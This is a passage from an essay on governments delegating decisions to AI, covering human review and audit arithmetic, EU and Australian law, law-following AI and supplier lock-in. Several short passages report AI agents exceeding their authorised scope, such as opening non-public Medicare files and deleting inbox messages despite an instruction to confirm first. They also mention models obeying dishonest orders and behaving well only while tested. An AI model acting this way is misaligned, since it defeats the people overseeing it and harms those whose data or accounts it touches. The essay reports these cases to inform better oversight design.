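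A caseworker using an AI system might be able to point to its advice, as Kentucky's judges could with official advice, or she might have nobody nearby to point to, like the operators at Three Mile Island. If her office treats the system's recommendation as the safe choice, she can use it to deflect blame. If a newspaper finds that a family was wrongly evicted, she may take the blame because the letter has her name on it, not the software designer's. In both cases, the people who chose and configured the system avoid explaining it.

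Schmitz and Bryson therefore require lines of responsibility to be just as well as clear. A rule that makes the caseworker answer for every error is clear, but it is unjust if she had no way to find the errors. Schmitz and Bryson add that people who work with an AI system must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly, and that an agency should use AI only where it does not weaken the agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

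### Ten reviewers and 3,000 decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 3,000 decisions a day for a benefits agency, and ten reviewers work seven hours each. Together they have 4,200 minutes, or 1.4 minutes per decision. That is about a third of the time staff have in Los Angeles, which is already too short.

If the reviewers instead examined 150 decisions chosen at random, they would have 28 minutes for each. If a fault affected 2% of all decisions, the chance that all 150 were sound would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The sample would contain three faulty decisions on average, and at least one about 95% of the time.

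An audit corrects few cases directly, but it can help the agency find and fix the cause of the errors. The fault would produce 60 wrong decisions a day, and reviewers would see only about three of them. If they glanced at all 3,000 decisions instead and caught even a tenth of the errors, they would correct six. But the ten reviewers would average less than one error each, so they might not notice that the errors had the same cause. A reviewer with 28 minutes for each decision has time to work out why it was wrong, so the agency can fix the cause for everyone.

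The 95% figure holds only if reviewers recognise every faulty decision they examine. If they recognised only two in three, it would drop to 87%. Rarer faults also take longer to find. A fault that affects one decision in a thousand would appear in a single day's sample only 14% of the time. The chance of it appearing would reach 95% after 20 working days, and by then about 60 people would have received a wrong decision.

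Reviewers should also spend some of the 28 minutes phoning the person concerned, since the file won't show that a letter went to an old address.

| Method | Time per case | What it is good at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on all 3,000 decisions | 1.4 minutes | Obvious slips, before they do harm | Anything that takes more than a glance |
| Audit of 150 random decisions | 28 minutes | Faults that recur | Rare faults, and most of the people affected until the agency looks for them |
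| Sign-off on refusals only, if there are 300 a day | 14 minutes | Wrong refusals, before they do harm | Awards that are too low, and payments to people who don't qualify |
| Appeals | Varies | Errors that people notice and contest | Errors affecting anyone who doesn't appeal |

The agency could combine these methods. If it spent half of the reviewers' time on refusals, each refusal would get seven minutes of review before it took effect, which is more than Los Angeles manages. The other half would allow 75 random audits a day, and the agency would need two days instead of one to have a 95% chance of detecting the 2% fault. The extra day seems a small drawback if it allows people to check the decisions that can leave someone without a home. WISeR, the American trial of AI screening for medical treatments, also reserves human sign-off for refusals.

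Appeals can't replace either kind of check. In Los Angeles, debtors respond to only 6% of the debt collection cases that creditors file. Green also notes that a successful appeal may come after the harm. If a tenth of the 60 people wronged each day appealed and all won, the agency would correct six cases and leave 54 uncorrected, unless it used those six to find the others.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) observes that human oversight also depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, however competent the reviewers are. A random sample of outputs can include the confident mistakes that escalation misses.

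### Testing the reviewers

An agency can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Each day it could insert ten claims whose correct answers it already knows, attach the wrong recommendation to each, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only two, the agency would learn that human sign-off was failing without waiting for a scandal. The test claims would have to look real and arrive without warning, and the agency would have to make sure they never led to actual decisions.

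An agency can also look for signs of weakening review in its ordinary records, which takes less effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the work gets more complicated. Either pattern could also mean reviewers have become more skilled, so the agency should use test cases to check before drawing conclusions. The same paper recommends moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue.

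Practice and explanations may not be enough to improve poor reviewers. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of how it worked and using it over several rounds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and says that overruling the system must not harm a reviewer's career. Protecting reviewers' careers is probably more important than the training, because the blame calculation above applies even to a reviewer who spots every error.

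### What the law requires

European law combines a right against automated decisions with duties to design systems that people can oversee. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

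The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green criticises, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency disclosed only a broad outline. One issue was whether the agency had made a decision, since the lender had the final say. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it.

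In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court gave more weight to the score's real authority than to the lender's formal authority. Similar reasoning might apply to a city whose caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, although the court was ruling on a credit score that one company supplied to another. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system actually used their data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough.

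The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

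These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not directly require an agency to show that its overseers catch errors. The article in The Parliament Magazine argues for compulsory tests of whether they do, and the delay leaves time to develop them.

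In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban should prevent dismissals that no manager has looked at. Whether it does more depends on how much a manager must do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's. If approving a list of names is enough, the law protects workers little more than a weak reading of "solely" would. A court that followed the SCHUFA reasoning would ask how far the manager had relied on the software.

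In Australia, an identifiable official was formally responsible throughout Robodebt, because social security law treats a decision made by a computer program as a decision of the department's head. That official could still be unaware of any particular case, or know about the fault and be unwilling to fix it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of when and how agencies automate decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms for outside experts to examine, and a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making.

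The government accepted the need for a general legal framework and consulted on one from late 2024. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. This helps people find out that a program was involved, but a Robodebt recipient could not have learned from it that the averaging was wrong, so the proposals for outside scrutiny and audit are more important.

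### When is delegation legitimate?

The American administrative law that Caputo takes as a model suggests several conditions for delegating decisions to AI.

The mandate must have limits. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle", and must explicitly authorize the agency before it can decide a major question. A city council could likewise let software calculate housing awards under a published formula but keep the power to change who qualifies. That would prevent the fourth grade of delegation, in which the system sets the rule, unless the council approved each new rule.

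The agency must also give reasons. A judge may not know enough to tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reason, not one it invented afterwards. This check is harder to apply to AI, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Worledge and colleagues cite this problem as one reason to link answers to documents. Caputo is more hopeful, and suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might one day reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human agency's.

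People affected by a rule should have a say before it takes effect and a way to challenge it afterwards. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. A tenants' group that saw the housing formula in advance might point out that seasonal workers have irregular incomes, which could prevent thousands of errors that reviewers would otherwise have to find one by one.

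Finally, whoever delegates must be able to take the power back, as a legislature can by repealing an agency's mandate. A city would need staff who can still decide claims, records they can read without the vendor's help, and a contract that lets it stop using the system. Having caseworkers run the office without the system for a week each year would show whether the city could take the power back.

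Green would apply much of this scrutiny before an agency buys anything. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and let the public review and approve the case. If the system violates basic rights or is unreliable, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The process would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, so it makes most sense for decisions about matters such as housing, income or liberty.

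It would also identify who is answerable. The official who signed the justification could be required to explain the audit results in public and suspend the system if errors passed an agreed limit. Caseworkers would answer for how carefully they reviewed the cases they were given time to examine. Neither could blame the software, and the official could not blame the caseworkers for a fault in the formula.

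### Do limits on an AI agent's authority hold?

A limited mandate is useful only if the system stays within it. The programs that calculated Dutch student grants could only calculate grants, but an AI agent can choose among many tools, and some may let it do things nobody authorised.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These cases show that an institution can't assume an agent will stay within a limit just because someone has told it to, though they don't show how often agents in ordinary use exceed their permissions.

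Telling an agent to ask first can fail in the same way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. An instruction influences what an agent tries to do, but the agent can still delete messages unless a technical barrier prevents it, such as a password that only lets it read them.

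Yan tested three ways to control an agent in a study of 113 people with no professional background in software. Each person supervised the agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked every action. A second group left those decisions to an automated reviewer. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

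The people who set rules did worst. They blocked about 40% of the unauthorised actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. In this group, a person had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead.

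Approving each action was the most effective method, but it still let through about four in ten unauthorised actions in an experiment with only 18 decisions. Real agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files.

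An institution can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't have to let each user choose. The housing director could give an agent access to current claims but block it from changing awards, opening another agency's records or sending money. Those limits would hold even when a caseworker wasn't paying attention. They would fail if the agent found a flaw in them or if someone gave it wider access to save time, so the office would need to test them and have somebody outside the project approve any wider access. With a log of every action, like the one the UAE's control tower keeps, the office could more easily check whether the agent had tried to get past the limits.

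OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own tests. A city that uses a company's model depends on the company to make such a decision, unless the city's contract lets it run its own tests and cut off the agent's access.

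## Does delegation give leaders more control or less?

Delegating decisions to AI systems usually gives leaders more control over their organisations, because software carries out instructions that staff might delay or disclose to journalists. It can also leave leaders dependent on the software's supplier and with little idea of how their instructions affect particular people.

### What the café manager knows

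In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge and can't pass it on in time. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn his argument into a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a small café chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort in advance, so she makes it only if she expects to keep some of the gain, which depends on who owns the café.

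If the manager can't pass on what she learns, the café is worthless to headquarters without her, so owning it gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. But if she owns the store and ovens and her talks with headquarters break down, she can carry on alone and still profit from what she knows, whereas she would leave with nothing if headquarters owned them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the whole chain does better in this case when managers own the cafés, because the managers work harder and headquarters works just as hard either way.

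Now suppose AI can extract her knowledge from sales records, transcripts and her own past decisions. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the ovens, and can run the two cafés as one business. Whether it should depends on two quantities:

- C, the coordination gain, is how many times more valuable a little extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
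- A, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it alpha, a letter that has a different meaning in the model by Athey and colleagues.)

Central ownership is better if C is greater than 1 + 3A.

The 3 comes from how the model divides the profits. Each party gets the average of what it would add across every possible order in which the three could join the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of those orders, and then adds only what she can earn alone. In one order out of six, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and ownership makes no difference to what she adds.

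Say an extra hour of learning is worth £60 when she and headquarters run her café together and £30 when she runs it alone, so A is 0.5. If she owns her café, she gets a sixth of the £60 plus half of the £30, which is £25. If headquarters owns both cafés, she earns nothing in the orders where she joins first, so she gets a sixth of £60 × C, which is £10 × C. Central ownership therefore motivates her more only if C is above 2.5, which is 1 + 3 × 0.5. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can still be better overall when C is somewhat below 2.5.

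All this assumes that headquarters can process what it learns. If it can handle only K cafés in a larger chain of N similar ones, the condition becomes C > (N/K) × (1 + A(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and A still at 0.5, the coordination gain must exceed 1.6 if headquarters can handle all ten, and 8 if it can handle only two. AI raises K, so it favours central control even where local knowledge was already easy to transfer.

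The model fits a housing office only in part. A caseworker doesn't own the office and can't take her claims elsewhere if she falls out with the director, so the bargaining over profits has no real counterpart. The argument about knowledge applies better. A director leaves hardship decisions to the caseworker who has spoken to the tenant, because most of what the caseworker learned won't fit on a form. If an AI system can get that information from a recording of the call, the director has one less reason to leave the decision to the caseworker.

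Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI still does badly in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times. They expect the human advantage to shrink to ever rarer cases. But hardship claims are mostly rare cases, so a welfare office may be among the last places where that advantage shrinks.

### Cookies and supermarkets

The clearest evidence that computers take decisions away from local managers long predates today's AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system through which headquarters told each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push, when to call in extra staff and even when to hand out free samples. The system based these instructions on live forecasts of customer numbers. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters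 by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much of it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures showing that large firms have gained market share. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in computing have also grown, much more in sales than in staff.

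These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. They measure the biggest firms' market share, and a big firm can still leave many decisions to its local managers. Cheap imports or lax competition policy could also have produced them. Only the two company histories show decisions moving from a store to a head office, and both companies are famous for centralising, so they may not be typical. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that researchers still need to test whether firms centralise authority after adopting AI.

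### Could AI move decisions outwards?

The opposite is also possible, according to Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter. He gives three reasons.

People at headquarters hold much of the knowledge that is hard to write down. In a franchise, head office staff understand marketing and supply chains, while local decisions often follow a manual. If AI makes knowledge easy to transfer, a café owner could get the head office's skills from software and leave the franchise.

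AI also lets one person do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also points to online marketplaces, where millions of small sellers get logistics, payments and analytics from a platform but still run their own businesses.

His last reason is that AI is spreading quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, a faster start than computers or the internet had. If everyone has the tools, headquarters gains no special advantage from them.

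Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept the point about knowledge at headquarters, but reply that the centre keeps its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. The marketplaces support Goldfarb's argument less well than he suggests. A seller on Amazon chooses her own products and prices, but Amazon decides where she appears in the search results, so authority has moved both to sellers and to Amazon. Goldfarb also says his prediction depends on competition among AI developers, and he warns that widely available AI would help people who plan cyberattacks or spread falsehoods.

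His argument is much weaker inside a government office, because it depends on people being able to leave. A café owner with good software can set up on her own, but a caseworker can't open a rival housing office, even if the same software helps her understand housing law as well as the city's lawyers do. The director still decides how much discretion she has. AI is more likely to shift power to the people the office serves. A tenant is harder to refuse wrongly if her own AI agent can read the rules, find the error and draft the appeal. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, hope that agents will act in this way as advocates against government and corporate overreach, provided states support open access to the best models.

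### Officials who can say no

A government needs people to carry out its orders, and that limits what its leaders can do. A head of state who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some might refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls this reliance on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny.

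Officials refuse illegal orders partly out of conscience and partly out of fear of punishment. An American official who deliberately violates someone's constitutional rights can go to prison, no matter who gave the order. An AI agent has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that unless its designers give it another reason to obey the law, a loyal agent will care about the law only so far as breaking it might get its principal into trouble. They call such agents "AI henchmen".

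A leader's control depends on how many people must carry out an order, as well as on their motives. A mayor might want to cut off benefits in a district that voted against him. If the order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12%. If AI agents handle the claims and only two administrators need to change the agents' instructions, the chance that both comply is 81%. These figures assume that officials decide independently. In practice, one refusal can encourage others, and one dismissal can frighten a whole office. But an order that needs fewer people nearly always has fewer chances to fail.

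Copies of an AI model are also far more alike than officials are, so if one copy carries out an unlawful order, the rest probably will too.

Lazar and Cuéllar describe the end point as a perfectly obedient, AI-run bureaucracy that leaders could wear "like an exoskeleton". No country has one. The UAE has gone further than most in announcing AI agents, but the jobs it has described for them mostly involve assisting staff. The claim is based on reasoning about what such a bureaucracy would make possible. It has some support from the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, in which AI models carried out dishonest instructions that about half of human agents refused.

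The same resistance can obstruct leaders who deserve to be obeyed. If a council wins an election by promising more generous hardship payments, caseworkers who disapprove of the policy may process the payments slowly, even though they have no mandate to obstruct it. So an institution can gain from reliable staff, human or artificial, as long as it can distinguish the mayor's order from the council's.

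### Too strong or too weak

A state can fail its citizens even when it controls its own officials. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as surviving in a "narrow corridor" between the "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to crush society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) concludes that if AI comes to match skilled adults at most mental work, it could push a society out of the corridor on either side.

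Delegating authority to AI could make the state too strong by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. Police mostly ignore drivers who do this, but the regulators could see exactly what the software did every time. The same thoroughness applied to benefits would catch every tenant who reported a work shift a day late. Bullock and colleagues see one possible advantage in full enforcement, because it would expose bad laws and create pressure to reform them. But reform would depend on whether the people hurt by those laws have enough political influence to get them changed.

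AI could make the state too weak by helping private actors hide from it. People could use AI to invent identities or build financial arrangements that no official can follow. Billions of agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than any agency can monitor. If public services stay slow while everything else speeds up, people may also stop seeing the state as worth obeying.

A single country could face both dangers at once. The American tax service audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. Bullock and colleagues blame this partly on an automated system that selects these returns because they are simple enough for it to process. A state with such software has strong control over people with simple finances and weak control over people with complicated ones. More capable AI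 could correct this imbalance by auditing the rich, but could worsen it if the rich have better AI for complicating their finances than the tax service has for untangling them.

Bullock and colleagues offer a framework and examples, so a government can't use their paper to determine which danger is closer. The paper does show the weakness of judging delegation only by whether it makes the state more powerful.

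### Should an AI agent refuse an unlawful order?

O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep the efficiency of AI agents while restoring some of the check that officials provide. They propose that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers build AI agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who told it to.

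Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code, which works for a speed limit but not for a phrase like "deliberate indifference". O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and judgments as written. They expect future agents to find the laws that apply, follow changes in them and consult lawyers in hard cases. They would also have the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the full rights of a legal person. In a critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation.

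To illustrate their fear, they describe a prisoner in an American state who must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to make the pharmacist stop the doses. The missed doses permanently damage his eyesight. He can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent had forged the note instead, he couldn't sue it, because the law allows suits only against a "person". The pharmacist acted in good faith, so in some states, where the government itself is almost immune from lawsuits, the prisoner would have nobody left to sue.

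The example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a legislature could close the gap by making the state liable for whatever its AI agents do, without changing how anyone designs them. O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to such liability rules. The case for having both is that compensation won't restore the prisoner's eyesight.

They also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether. They take no firm position on when that would be right, but they doubt it is right in general, because citizens would lose better services, governments may need trusted AI to supervise the AI that companies use, and rival states might use AI agents anyway. They propose instead that an agent must demonstrate that it rigorously follows the law before it can hold a sensitive post. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise argues that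 before giving an agent power, governments must verify that it follows the law, even when someone instructs it not to.

Law-following AI is hard to verify in practice. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and agents have already exceeded the limits their operators set. The idea is also still new. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and warns that individual participants may disagree with much of it.

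### Who decides what is unlawful?

An agent that refuses unlawful orders needs somebody's view of what the law is, and each candidate has drawbacks.

If the government's own lawyers decide what is legal, leaders can seek out the answer they want. Before Australia launched its Robodebt welfare debt scheme, officials were told that income averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that reached Cabinet said it wouldn't. An AI agent that relied on the department's official position would have sent out the debt notices.

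If the developer trains the model to refuse orders that the developer considers illegal, a private company gains a veto over an elected government. Voters can't dismiss the company, and officials may not be able to tell whether a refusal reflects the law or the company's wish to avoid a scandal.

Courts have the best claim to decide, but they usually rule late and can be wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an AI agent that followed the courts would have demanded that parents repay their whole allowance over one missing receipt.

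A sensible arrangement would probably have the agent refuse an order outright when a statute or judgment clearly forbids it, and send doubtful orders to a lawyer who doesn't answer to the leader giving them. This need not take many lawyers. If an agency makes 3,000 decisions a day and one in a hundred raises a real doubt, lawyers would review 30 cases a day. At an hour each, that is full-time work for four or five people. Most orders that matter are also general ones, such as "average everyone's income", and one lawyer could examine such an order once, before the first letter goes out. The weak point is the lawyer's independence, which a determined leader would attack first.

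Even with good lawyers, the proposal covers only orders that break the law. Lazar and Cuéllar worry about "autocratic legalism", in which leaders use legal means to dismantle the limits on their power. Suppose the mayor persuades his council to pass a rule that sounds neutral but harms the hostile district most. If the courts let it stand, a law-following agent will apply it fully and immediately. Human officials might still delay, or tell a reporter what the rule was for.

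That is a real loss, but designing agents to refuse lawful orders they judge to be wrong would be worse, because nobody elected the people who would choose the agents' morals. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with somebody's values. The better remedy for cruel but lawful orders is to keep some human officials where they can see such orders and object.

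### Do institutions need people or results?

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, take one extreme of this disagreement in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. In their view, institutions such as courts, universities and the press adapt because the people in them take risks, argue and challenge how things are done, and AI systems remove the occasion for argument by supplying the answer.

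*The Agentic State*, a white paper by Luukas Ilves, the Estonian government's former chief information officer, and co-authors, starts from the opposite concern, that a state risks its legitimacy if it can't deliver what its citizens expect. It presents AI agents as a way to rebuild government around results, with agents doing much of the administrative work while people set the goals and limits.

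Neither work compares institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. Hartzog and Silbey reason from how AI systems work and what institutions need to last. Ilves and his co-authors propose a programme of reform and illustrate what might be possible. The studies that come closest to testing these arguments offer mixed evidence. The finding that Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI fits the fear about expertise, though the study can't prove that AI was the cause. The bail studies fit the case for capable government, since judges who overruled a good algorithm mostly made worse choices.

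Hartzog and Silbey's word "destroys" is too strong for most of what governments have done with AI so far. A program that adds up payslips doesn't end any useful discussion, because caseworkers never learned much by disagreeing about sums. Hartzog and Silbey are more convincing about decisions such as what counts as hardship, because discussing them helps staff discover that a rule has stopped working.

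Optimists' more common mistake is to assume that a better AI system produces a better institution. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the findings.

### The supplier's share of control

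Leaders don't keep all the control they take from their officials. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, knowledge moves from a café manager to headquarters, which owns the system that holds it. But if a city rents an AI model, its caseworkers' knowledge may end up in a system that somebody else owns.

The cost of going back to human staff can let an AI supplier raise its price. Suppose a city replaces caseworkers who cost £2 million a year with an AI system that costs £0.5 million. When the contract comes up for renewal three years later, going back to caseworkers would cost £3 million for recruiting and training, plus £2 million a year. Over another three-year contract, that comes to £9 million, or £3 million a year. The supplier can therefore charge almost £3 million a year, nearly 50% more than the caseworkers used to cost, and renewing would still be cheaper for the city.

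If a rival supplier offers the same service for £0.6 million a year and the £0.3 million cost of switching is spread over three years, switching would cost the city £0.7 million a year, and the first supplier can't charge much more than that. Goldfarb's condition about competition among developers therefore matters as much to governments as to café owners. A city can also improve its bargaining position by owning its records, written rules and test cases, since these are most of what a new supplier would need.

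A supplier's control over its model is harder to manage than its price. An update may change how the system applies "exceptional hardship" in every pending claim, even though no one at the city decided to change the policy. The supplier may also withdraw a model for good safety reasons and leave the city unable to process claims that week. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state. No government has yet reported giving way to such pressure, but a supplier can have influence without making threats, because officials who know they can't replace it will avoid quarrelling with it.

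### More control, less knowledge

Leaders can gain control over what their institutions decide while learning less about whom the decisions affect. Suppose a housing office pays £400 a month to each of 100 tenants in hardship. To save money, the director orders the office to stop paying anyone who chose to work fewer hours. Thirty tenants did, so she expects to save £12,000 a month.

When ten caseworkers each handle three of these tenants, six apply the order. The other four keep paying and come to the director's office to explain why: one tenant is nursing her dying mother, and another cut his hours on a doctor's advice. The director is annoyed and saves only £7,200, but she learns something about the people her rule affects.

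With an AI system, all 30 payments stop the next day. The director saves £12,000 and nobody comes to her office. In the model by Athey and colleagues, this counts as a success because she gets her preferred option without looking at any cases. But if five of the 30 tenants then lose their homes, and emergency accommodation costs the city £2,500 a month for each, the bill is £12,500, which is £500 more than she saved. She wanted to reduce spending, and she had less control over that despite her complete control over the payments.

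Brynjolfsson and Hitzig seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since in their account headquarters gains both information and control. But a computer system holds the added information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people can consciously process as little as 60 bits of information a second, and AI doesn't raise that limit for the director. This hardly matters for the owner of a cookie chain, who can learn most of what she wants to know from sales figures. The director's figures would show 30 payments stopped and £12,000 saved, but nothing about the dying mother. To learn about her, the director would have to ask the system for the 30 files before the order took effect and spend an afternoon reading them.
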